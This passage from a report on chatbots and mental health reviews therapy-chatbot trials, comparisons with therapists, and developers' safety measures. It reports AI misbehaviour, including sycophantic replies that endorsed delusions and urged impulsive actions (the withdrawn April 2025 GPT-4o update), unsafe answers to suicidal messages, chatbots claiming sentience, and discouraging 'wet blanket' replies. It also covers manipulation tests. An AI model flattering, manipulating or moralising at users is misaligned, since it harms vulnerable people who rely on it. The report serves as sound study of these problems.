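Dependence on the chatbot is harder to address with a referral, because the user has to rely less on the chatbot making it. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, participants relied more on AI if it had acted like a therapist, promised confidentiality or encouraged them to keep talking. These are correlations, and people who already relied on a chatbot may have prompted such replies. Still, if a chatbot recommends a therapist and then invites the user to keep talking, the invitation is easier to follow than the recommendation. Users who are content with their dependence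 may see no need for treatment, so a suggestion to see a friend at the weekend might suit them better than a therapist's number.

A person with a delusion often has no insight, meaning they do not recognise the belief as a symptom. A man who is certain that his neighbours are listening through the walls may think he needs the police or a lawyer, and a suggestion to see a psychiatrist implies that he is wrong. He could ignore the suggestion, or decide that the chatbot is part of the plot. He may still accept help for a problem he does recognise, such as fear or three nights without sleep, and a chatbot could honestly suggest a doctor for those. If he refuses that too, help will probably depend on someone who knows him noticing that he has changed.

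Referral helps least when users do not notice they are being persuaded. A woman persuaded by a chatbot to invest in a risky fund does not feel ill. Instead of a therapist, she needs an independent financial adviser before she buys, or her bank or a regulator afterwards. A chatbot with hidden instructions to sell the fund is unlikely to suggest any of them.

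## Chatbots compared with human professional support

Referring someone to a therapist or crisis line makes sense only if that help is likely to do more for them than the chatbot would, which depends on the task. A chatbot might ease mild depression and be available at three in the morning but handle a delusion badly, so a good result on one task is a poor guide to its performance on others.

### The Therabot and Woebot trials

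The best-known trial of a therapy chatbot is *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Dartmouth College in the US tested Therabot, a language model they had trained further on therapy dialogues curated by experts. They recruited 210 adults with marked symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

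The figures in the table come from *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a summary by the National Elf Service. Depression scores range from 0 to 27. The last two rows give Cohen's *d*, the difference between the groups in standard deviations. Researchers usually call a *d* of 0.8 or more a large effect.

| Measure | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in depression score, Therabot | 6.1 | 7.9 |
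| Fall in depression score, waiting list | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Advantage of Therabot on anxiety (*d*) | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Advantage of Therabot on weight concerns (*d*) | 0.82 | 0.63 |

These are good results, but the most widely quoted figure overstates them. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives an average 51% reduction in depressive symptoms, which is the change among Therabot users alone. After eight weeks, the scores of people on the waiting list had also fallen, more than half as far as the users' scores.

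Therabot also had a good deal of human help. The trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025, *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*). Staff read the chatbot's replies after it had sent them and contacted users to correct mistakes. If a classifier detected a possible crisis, the app showed a button for contacting emergency services or a crisis line, and a staff member called or texted the user, according to Hepburn in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*. Therabot kept talking to the user in the meantime.

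Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. Users sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff intervened about once per thousand messages. At the same rates, a service with a million users would need about 140,000 safety interventions in eight weeks, and its staff would have to read roughly 260 million replies. The trial is therefore evidence about closely supervised chatbots used by people who are not in crisis.

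Woebot Health tried to keep its chatbot, Woebot, from sending bad replies. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 160 US adults used one of two versions of Woebot for two weeks in late 2023. One version followed fixed rules. In the other, an early OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote some of the replies, and other software checked every message before it reached the model and every reply before it reached the user.

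Reviewers found no breach of the safety rules in 2,207 generated replies. If errors were independent, this is still compatible with a true breach rate of up to about one in 740. Reviewers passed one reply telling a hungover user that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". Users said the generative version understood their problem 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the other version, but they were about equally satisfied with both. The trial was not designed to detect a difference in symptoms, and all the researchers worked for Woebot Health.

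### Why beating a waiting list is not enough

People on a waiting list know they are not being treated yet, and may put off looking for other help because the researchers have promised them the treatment later. Meanwhile, the chatbot's users get daily attention and a reason to expect improvement. They could therefore do better than the people on the waiting list even if the chatbot's therapeutic content contributed little. The comparison also leaves out therapists, so it cannot show whether they would have helped more than the chatbot.

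*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for adults with social anxiety. CBT is a structured treatment in which people test unhelpful thoughts and change what they do. Some participants got weekly written feedback from a person, some got feedback drafted by OpenAI models, and some worked through the course alone. People on the course ended up far less anxious than those on a waiting list (*d* = 1.23). But those who had feedback did not finish with a lower average anxiety score than those who worked alone (26.2 compared with 24.4, out of 68). The waiting list averaged 40.0.

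The course itself may have produced most of the improvement. If the researchers had compared the AI feedback only with the waiting list, the feedback would have looked like an excellent treatment. However, only 20 of the 44 people who worked alone completed the final questionnaire, so a modest benefit from feedback remains possible.

The trial also compared AI feedback with human feedback. Anxiety scores were 1.15 points higher with AI, a difference that could be due to chance (95% interval from 3.62 points lower to 5.91 points higher). This does not show that the two are equal, because the trial could not rule out that AI was worse by more than 3.32 points, the agreed margin for calling it "non-inferior". The researchers had planned to recruit 480 people but stopped at 263. Ten of the 13 human therapists were students in their final term, and a psychologist checked every AI message before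 sending it.

### Trials with a human comparison

In the largest trial to compare a chatbot with therapists, the chatbot did better. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to a chatbot called Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, Kai's users scored 2.17 points lower on a 21-point anxiety scale than the therapy group, and their well-being had improved more. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the three groups.

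Kai's users also scored 2.15 points lower than students on the waiting list, so group therapy was no better for anxiety than no treatment. Outperforming it therefore does not show that Kai matches effective therapy. The students had only mild to moderate distress, and the lead researcher is chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*. Kai's users also became less likely to say that they intended to seek traditional therapy, which is reasonable if they had recovered but worrying if they had a problem that Kai did not help, such as trauma. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing*, includes a second experiment comparing Kai with individual therapy, which would be a fairer test.

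Smaller trials have been less encouraging. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 Turbo with trained student counsellors, whom participants also believed to be AI. Among 90 young adults, neither did significantly better than no treatment, though participants rated the human help as more beneficial. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone, and found no significant differences in depression or anxiety.

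The meta-analysis *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression symptoms* found a modest benefit for depression across ten studies (*d* = 0.40) and almost none for anxiety across eight (*d* = 0.03). The large effects of Therabot and Kai on anxiety may therefore depend on the product, the participants or the comparison. None of these trials compared a chatbot with a course of one-to-one therapy from experienced therapists, so they cannot show that the two are equally good.

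### How therapists and chatbots reply

In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025), 17 licensed US therapists typed replies to the same scripted messages that the researchers had sent to chatbots in May 2024. In one scenario, a client was caught between a girlfriend and disapproving parents. In the other, a client described depression and social anxiety and then suicidal thoughts. The table shows averages across both scenarios.

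| Type of reply | Therapists | Chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asked for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Made a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Affirmed something the client did or said | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassured the client | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Total words | 393 | 1,415 |

The therapists then read conversations with ChatGPT, Pi and Replika. They thought the chatbots validated feelings well but gave advice without first gathering enough information. Pi told the client that it was unfortunate his girlfriend had "reacted with anger and threats". One therapist objected that this might be unfair to her, since the chatbot had only his account. A therapist who asks what happened can find out whether validation is warranted.

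In the suicidal scenario, the therapists said they would become more directive and stay with the client until help was in place. The chatbots gave plenty of instructions about everyday problems but became tentative in the crisis. Only three of the seven chatbots gave a specific number to call, though newer models nearly always name a resource.

The scripted client sent the same next message regardless of the reply, which put therapists at a disadvantage because their questions got no answers. The therapists also knew they were judging chatbots, which may have made them more critical.

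A later study by the company Limbic hid this information and had a different result. In it, 227 people had live sessions with a language model, a model that used Limbic's added clinical reasoning system, or a licensed CBT therapist. Limbic's *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* reports that 22 clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted the session. They rated the models with Limbic's system above the therapists, according to City AM's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, a company press release. This is good evidence that a chatbot can conduct a skilful CBT session, but the ratings do not measure whether anyone's symptoms improved.

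### Stigma and unsafe replies

A Stanford-led team (Moore, Grabb and colleagues) tested whether language models meet the standards that clinical guidelines set for therapists. They gave each model instructions based on those guidelines to help it perform as well as possible.

In the first experiment, the researchers gave the models short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or only everyday worries, and asked questions such as whether the model would work closely with the person. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time, and Llama 3.1 405B 75% of the time. Most models showed more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression. Survey answers may not predict how a chatbot responds to a user, but similar answers in conversation could discourage someone from getting help.

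For the second experiment, the researchers wrote ten messages that someone with a serious symptom might send, two for each of five symptoms. They also collected replies from 16 human therapists.

| Source of replies | Appropriate replies |
| --- | --- |
| Human therapists, all messages | 93% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 models, all messages | Under 80% |
| Same models, suicidal thoughts | About 80% |
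| GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, delusions | About 45% |
| Five commercial therapy chatbots, all messages | About 50% |

Some of the unsafe replies answered a veiled message about suicide as if it were an ordinary request for information. Models did much better with mania, where almost all their replies were appropriate.

Ten messages are too few to estimate rates precisely, and the models are now old. The scoring of replies to delusions was also strict. For one of the two delusion messages, a reply passed only if it told the user that the belief was false, and every model failed because it asked the user to say more instead. Asking is not necessarily a mistake, since clinicians often begin that way. But one commercial chatbot, Noni, replied as if the belief were true, which no clinical approach would support.

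### How clinicians work with delusions

Moore, Grabb and colleagues based their standards on ten documents used to guide or train therapists in the US and UK. Five warn against colluding with delusions, and seven recommend redirecting clients, for example by challenging their thinking appropriately. Nine stress the relationship between therapist and client, which makes it easier for clients to accept being challenged.

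A clinician would usually avoid either agreeing or arguing with a man who falsely believes that his neighbours are listening through the walls. The clinician might instead acknowledge his distress by saying that it must be exhausting never to feel private at home.

The clinician would then go through the evidence with him, asking when he first noticed it, what exactly he heard, how sure he is from 0 to 100, and whether anything else could explain the sounds. They might agree on a small test, such as noting whether the sounds also occur when the neighbours are away. If his certainty drops from 95 to 70, he has begun to doubt the belief for his own reasons, and is less likely to feel that the clinician has taken the neighbours' side.

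With his permission, the clinician would also talk to someone who knows him, such as a sister, who might report that he stopped sleeping a month ago or has started using cannabis. The clinician would look for physical causes and treat the illness, often with antipsychotic medication, and with a hospital stay if he were in danger. Guidelines also cover practical matters such as housing and work, because losing his flat while ill would make it harder for him to recover.

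A well-designed chatbot could give the first reply and ask some of the questions. It could not examine him, prescribe medication or, in most cases, get his sister's account. It would also have to stay sceptical through hundreds of messages from someone who badly wants agreement.

### Evidence that professional care helps

The best evidence for treating psychosis early comes from randomised trials of specialist teams, which combine medication, therapy, family support and help with work or study. Christoph Correll and colleagues pooled ten of these trials, with 2,176 patients, in a 2018 meta-analysis in *JAMA Psychiatry*. Patients treated by specialist teams were about a quarter less likely to go into hospital than those in ordinary care, and had milder symptoms. Unlike most chatbot trials, these trials compared one treatment with another. They did not separately study people whose psychosis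 was linked to a chatbot, but those people have the same symptoms, and there is no obvious reason the treatment would not work for them.

Evidence for crisis lines is weaker, because researchers cannot ethically leave calls unanswered to create a control group. A 2007 study by Madelyn Gould and colleagues assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to US crisis lines. Callers' intent to die decreased during the call, and their hopelessness continued to ease in the following weeks. However, people tend to call at their worst moment, so some would have felt better without calling.

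A later experiment by Gould's team, published in 2013, came closer to showing cause and effect because it randomised when crisis centres received training in suicide intervention. By the end of the call, people who spoke to trained counsellors seemed less suicidal and more hopeful than those who spoke to untrained ones. What counsellors do therefore appears to matter, but neither study shows that crisis lines reduce deaths. Chatbot trials offer even less evidence on this point, because most have excluded people at high risk of suicide.

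### When human support fails

Professional care often fails to cure people, and it can also do harm. Hlynsson and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 40% of people with social anxiety do not recover fully after the best available treatments. In a survey of 14,587 people who had received psychological treatment in England and Wales, published by Mike Crawford and colleagues in 2016, about one in 20 reported lasting bad effects, though the survey cannot show that therapy caused all of them.

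Some discomfort is part of treatment. In the Swedish trial, 47% of participants reported more anxiety at some point, as expected in a course in which people face what they fear. Participants reported negative effects about as often with AI feedback as with human feedback.

Therapists can also give people false beliefs. In the 1980s and 1990s, some used hypnosis and leading questions to "recover" memories of childhood abuse, and some clients became convinced of events that had never happened. Most of these therapists meant well, but they supplied details to clients who trusted them and took the clients' growing conviction as confirmation. Researchers worry that chatbots can mislead users in the same way.

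Therapists may also validate clients too much, because they usually hear only one side of a family quarrel and those in private practice lose income when a client leaves. Moore, Grabb and colleagues add that clinicians' own stigma can lead to worse care and missed diagnoses. In their test, about 7% of the therapists' replies were inappropriate.

A chatbot's errors differ from a therapist's mainly in how many people they affect and who can correct them. A bad therapist may harm dozens of clients, while a bad update to a popular chatbot can reach millions of people in a day. But the developer can also correct the chatbot for all its users at once, and there is no comparably quick way to retrain all therapists.

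### Availability, continuity and accountability

Chatbots' clearest advantage over therapists is availability. Therabot users wrote to it in the middle of the night about insomnia and before situations that made them anxious, according to The New York Times' *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025). A therapist typically sees a client for one hour a week.

Therapists are also scarce. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives an average of 1,600 US patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. A therapist who held 25 sessions a week for 48 weeks a year, and gave each patient 12 sessions, could treat 100 patients a year and would need 16 years to see all 1,600. For many people with mild symptoms, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no treatment, so comparing chatbots with a waiting list is more relevant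 to them than to someone who already has a therapist.

It is less clear whether chatbots or therapists offer better continuity. A chatbot with a memory feature can recall a conversation from months ago, but its developer may replace the underlying model or close the service without asking the user. Therapists may move away or retire, but they can usually prepare the client and pass on their notes. A therapist who has known someone for a year can also notice changes that the person does not mention, such as weight loss or a flat voice.

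Human professionals are easier to hold to account than chatbots. A licensed therapist must keep records and answers to a regulator, which can take complaints from clients and stop the therapist from practising, although licensing does not prevent bad therapy. Moore, Grabb and colleagues note that the US does not regulate therapy chatbots in a comparable way.

### Whether care reverses a chatbot's influence

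None of these trials recruited people whom a chatbot had misled and then tested whether professional help changed their minds. The trials show that treatment can reduce symptoms, but a person could become less depressed and still believe a chatbot's false claims.

The closest evidence comes from individual patients, such as a Californian woman whose delusions about her dead brother disappeared while she was in hospital. Her recovery seems to have depended more on treating the psychosis than on correcting what the chatbot had written.

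A study of less severe cases would need a comparison group. A chatbot's influence fades by itself, as it did in the political experiments, so researchers who only compared people before and after therapy would attribute that change to the therapist. They could recruit people who regret decisions they made on a chatbot's advice, offer half of them a few sessions straight away, have the other half wait, and compare the two groups' beliefs and further losses.

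### Combining chatbots and clinicians

Clinicians can review a chatbot's messages before or after users receive them. Therabot's staff read replies after they were sent, so a harmful message could do damage before anyone noticed. In the Swedish trial, a psychologist approved each AI message before it was sent, which is safer but too slow for live conversation. The psychologist changed none of the messages. The drafts may all have been good, but a reviewer who sees hundreds of acceptable drafts may also stop reading carefully. Future trials could test this by including a few deliberately flawed drafts.

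Approving drafts could still save time. Therapists on such courses spend about 20 minutes a week on each patient's feedback, so if checking a draft took five minutes, one psychologist could support four times as many people. Lamm and colleagues (2026) found early support for using language models to assist therapists in online CBT, but concluded that the benefits for clinics and patients have not yet been shown.

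According to EurekAlert!, Kai's system instead alerts a human team, on call around the clock, when it detects acute distress or risk. This needs far fewer staff than reading everything, but the team can help only the users the system flags, and a cheerful user with a growing delusion might never trigger an alert.

In another arrangement, the therapist stays in charge and the patient uses an AI tool between sessions. Habicht and colleagues (2025) studied this in therapist-led groups in England's National Health Service and concluded that it was a promising way to improve results and keep people in treatment. The study's corresponding author works for Limbic, which makes such tools. This seems the most sensible combination for adults with mild or moderate symptoms, because the tool is available at night and the therapist, who knows the patient, can notice if it gives bad advice.

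Clinicians can help without new software by asking patients whether they use a chatbot. The question should be as routine and free of blame as one about alcohol. A therapist could ask what patients talk to it about, how long the conversations last, whether it has ever disagreed with them, and whether they have told it anything they have told nobody else. If the patient is willing, they could read a recent conversation together. Sophie Rottenberg might not have answered such questions honestly, but they would have given her an opening to tell her therapist what she had told ChatGPT.

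## Changing the chatbot's behaviour and warning the user

Clinicians can help only the users who reach them, but developers can act earlier by training a chatbot to agree less readily, testing it for manipulation before release, or warning users and encouraging them to stop. Most published results for these measures describe the chatbot's replies, and far fewer show whether users made better decisions or felt less lonely or distressed.

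### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that the model endorsed harmful and delusional statements. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

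Part of the cause was a new training signal that OpenAI had added, which rewarded replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated tests gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who got the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the good ratings.

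An A/B test of this kind is bad at catching sycophancy and may favour it, since people who enjoy flattery will press the thumbs-up. Asking the same users a month later how the advice turned out would be a fairer test. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add sycophancy tests and let behaviour problems block a release even when ratings are good.

### OpenAI's work with clinicians

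In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to users in distress. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal replies and rating the model's replies. ChatGPT also began to move sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. The table shows the results OpenAI reported for the new version.

| Type of conversation | Fall in poor replies in real use (estimate) | Fall in poor replies, rated by experts | Automated score, August to October |
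| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The experts compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns show comparisons with the August version of GPT-5. The expert ratings and automated scores both come from deliberately difficult conversations.

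The falls are relative, and OpenAI did not give the rates of poor replies in real use. A 65% fall could mean a drop from 10% to 3.5% or from 40% to 14%. Clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies. Two clinicians who each approved half the replies at random would agree on 50% of them. The update very probably improved ChatGPT's replies, but these figures do not show whether users became less deluded, suicidal or dependent.

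A later change helps ChatGPT detect risk that builds up across conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In its tests of GPT-5.5 Instant across several conversations, safe replies increased by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases involving harm to others.

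Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without these notes, so the company may give up little by using this safeguard. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and an inaccurate note could make ChatGPT treat someone as suicidal in later conversations. The system covers only self-harm and violence, so it probably would not catch a delusion that grows without either.

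### Anthropic's attempts to reduce sycophancy

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in ordinary use. Researchers used automated tools to find about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them. This figure is not comparable with the much higher approval rates in the *Science* paper, which counted only replies that took a clear position.

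Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships were the subject of 12% of all the conversations and about a third of the sycophantic ones, so Anthropic concentrated on them. It found that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships and 15% of those on other subjects.

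Pushback seems to explain little of the problem, though. If the 18% and 9% rates applied to every subject, the extra pushback would raise sycophancy about relationships by only half a percentage point. People's one-sided accounts of their quarrels, which Anthropic also mentions, probably matter more. Anthropic used both patterns to write artificial conversations for training. Claude produced two replies to each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles.

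The researchers tested the effect of the new training by giving new models the opening of real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. A new model reads the earlier replies as its own, which makes it harder for it to respond differently. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and sycophancy also fell on other subjects. Many things change between models, so Anthropic does not attribute the whole improvement to the new training. It also had no data on what users did after the conversations.

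An earlier comparison shows that progress on one test may not carry over to another. *Protecting well being of users* reports that, in simulated conversations, the Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for both sycophancy and encouraging delusions. But when they had to continue a broad set of older conversations, some of them sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, and found that this sometimes felt excessive.

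The same tension appears in newer models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more often gave "wet blanket" replies, meaning discouraging, dismissive or moralising ones. Such a reply could also harm someone who had found the courage to leave a violent partner. New models also don't always improve on the previous one. Anthropic describes the mental health results for Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as comparable to those of Opus 5.

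The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is the closest evidence on whether such training would help people. Users of the neutral GPT-4o finished the trial slightly more satisfied with their social lives than users of the sycophantic version, but the researchers had created the two versions by giving the model instructions, not by training it.

### When users prefer agreement

Developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it keeps people using the product, according to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. OpenAI's release of the April 2025 update fits this argument, because the company gave good user ratings more weight than its testers' doubts. But OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that people enjoyed a chatbot less when its instructions made it more sycophantic than usual. Developers may therefore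 profit most from mild agreement, which users experience as good advice.

Correcting a chatbot can also upset the people most attached to it. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when an update changes a companion app's personality. A company that suddenly made its companion less affectionate might reduce dependence in the long run but cause distress at first. Giving users notice and changing the companion gradually might reduce that distress.

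After the April update, OpenAI also promised to let users choose from several default personalities. People who dislike flattery could then avoid it, but those who most want agreement could choose the most agreeable version. A developer could prevent this by letting users choose the tone while applying the same standard in every version for when to endorse a user's actions.

### Testing for manipulation before release

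Sycophancy tests examine how a chatbot treats its user when nobody has told it to mislead anyone. Google DeepMind also tests whether someone could deliberately use its models to manipulate people. In September 2025, it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety rules (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and this could reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale.

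The company looks for early signs that a model is approaching the threshold. If a model reaches it, staff must add safeguards, such as further safety training, monitoring of use and action against abusive accounts. They must also write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must approve the safety case before the company releases the model to the public. Reviewers may consider whether competitors already offer similarly capable models with few safeguards. This makes sense if one more such model adds little danger, but it also makes each release easier to justify as competitors' models become more manipulative.

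According to King, these tests are based on the Gemini experiments described earlier, so they are among the few pre-release checks that measure an effect on people. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also covers harmful manipulation and includes testing by outside organisations.

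A separate test measures only whether models try to persuade. In August 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus nearly always tried to when asked about controversial and conspiratorial topics, and did so less often on plainly harmful ones. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a follow-up published by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini models had become worse. A model that refused such requests would be less useful to a fraudster, even if it could still manipulate people.

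Google DeepMind calls its threshold exploratory. It is a poor fit for most harms to individual chatbot users because it concerns misuse and large-scale harm. When a chatbot praises a user's plan to cut off his sister, no one is misusing it, and only one family is harmed. Even if this happened in a million families, each case would look like ordinary bad advice. Developers therefore also need sycophancy tests, but neither these nor tests against the threshold can catch a covert sales instruction that another company adds after release.

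### Labels, warnings and AI literacy

The simplest measure aimed at users is a label saying that the chatbot is not human. The EU now requires providers to make this clear, according to News Decoder's *How hard can it be to break up with a bot?*. A label protects people from being deceived about what they are talking to, but it seems to do little against flattery, since the stated source of the approval made no difference in the *Science* experiments.

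Telling users that a chatbot is biased may not protect them either. Research cited in *Alignment Without Understanding* found that people respond warmly to a computer's flattery even when they recognise it as insincere or inaccurate. The election experiments by Lin and colleagues show that an AI can influence users who know its aim, but they had no unwarned group for comparison, so the warning may have reduced the effect.

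A specific warning at the right moment might work better than a general one at the bottom of the screen. For example, before someone sends an angry letter that a chatbot helped write, the service could warn them that the chatbot was given only one side of the story. Researchers could test this by showing the warning to half of the users and comparing how many in each half revise the letter.

Repeated reminders that a chatbot is not human could harm isolated users. A widower who talks to a companion app every evening probably already knows that it is software. Hourly reminders may make him feel ashamed of the conversation or more alone, especially when he is confiding something he has told nobody else. A trial could compare loneliness and suicidal thoughts in users who get the reminders and users who do not.

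Reminders also work badly if the chatbot contradicts them by presenting itself as sentient, as it did in nearly all the chat logs that Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied. A "This is an AI" banner is unlikely to outweigh hundreds of affectionate messages that suggest otherwise. Training the chatbot not to present itself as sentient would address the problem more directly, and would not single out lonely users.

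AI-literacy training has slightly better evidence, because the exercise in which people play the part of a language model made them harder for an AI to persuade. Few of the other measures have been shown to affect people. But people's ratings of their own AI literacy did not predict how far the AI persuaded them, so the exercise may have worked by making them suspicious rather than by improving their understanding. If so, it could also make them resist good arguments.

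### Breaks, session limits and memory

In 2025 OpenAI added gentle reminders to take a break during long sessions, but its announcement included no results for them. The reminders may also miss many young adults at risk of psychosis, because this group's sessions were not clearly longer than other people's in Buck and Maheux's survey.

A much longer break does seem to help. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (coefficient −0.10, P = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they started using AI again (−0.16, P = 0.02). The 14-day group also met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

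Most participants (84.4%) said they used AI most often for productivity rather than companionship. Participants said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. This suggests that a five-minute pause would not have the same benefit, because people could wait for the chatbot instead of asking a colleague. Participants also knew which group they were in, which may have influenced how lonely they said they were.

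A limit on session length could also help by ending a conversation that has gone wrong. Anthropic's tests suggest that a model has difficulty correcting course when it reads earlier sycophantic replies as its own. A new conversation removes that history, but the sycophancy may continue if the service carries over a memory profile. Such profiles made several models much more sycophantic in the experiment by Jain and colleagues.

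Deleting all memory would prevent the chatbot from connecting warning signs from different days. OpenAI's safety summaries suggest a compromise, in which a service keeps a few facts relevant to safety but doesn't use the user's opinions and preferences to personalise its advice. Session limits should have an exception for users in crisis, because cutting off a suicidal user mid-sentence could be dangerous, and the user might move to a less careful service.

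### A user with a delusion

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that aircraft above his house are stealing his thoughts. If the chatbot agrees, it may strengthen the belief, as GPT-4o seems to have done for the woman who was looking for her brother. If it bluntly tells him he is wrong, he may close the app or decide that the chatbot is part of the plot. In political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people without delusions tended to see a chatbot that questioned their views as highly biased. Someone with a delusion would probably be at least as likely to lose trust in it.

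The table shows four possible middle courses, with invented replies.

| Approach | Example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledge the fear, then deny the belief | "That sounds terrifying. No aircraft can take your thoughts." | He may hear only the denial |
| Acknowledge the fear, then ask about the evidence | "When did this start? How sure are you, from 0 to 100?" | The questions may help him to elaborate the belief |
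| Set the belief aside and deal with immediate needs | "You've hardly slept. Could your sister stay tonight?" | He may take silence as agreement |
| Stop echoing and personalising | A short reply in plain words that adds nothing to the story | He may find it cold |

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to use the first approach. In an example OpenAI published, the chatbot says it can see the user is scared, then states, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It suggests a breathing exercise and contact with a doctor, a friend or a crisis line, and invites the user to keep talking. The evidence for this approach is that experts found fewer poor replies in the updated model. They rated the text, so their ratings do not show whether a deluded person would accept the reply.

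Asking about the evidence is closer to what clinicians do, but they can watch the patient's reaction and speak to relatives. A chatbot that keeps asking for more detail could help the man build a fuller theory. Standards for chatbots also conflict on this point. For one message expressing a delusion, a reply failed the test by Moore, Grabb and colleagues if it asked the user to say more instead of denying the belief. Training a chatbot to pass that test might make it worse at the approach many clinicians would choose.

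A chatbot that deals with sleep and safety first avoids a dispute about whether the man is ill. The case for this approach rests on clinical reasoning. The chatbot would still have to answer honestly if he asked whether it believed him.

*New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an "amplification spiral" in which the chatbot copies the user's way of speaking and personalises its replies. The fourth approach would weaken these two parts of the spiral. A developer could reduce both without making the chatbot argue with anyone. If the man calls the aircraft "the Watchers", the chatbot could go on calling them aircraft. This needs no diagnosis and would do little harm to a user who turned out to be writing a novel. But the spiral is a proposed explanation, so the benefit of interrupting it is also hypothetical.

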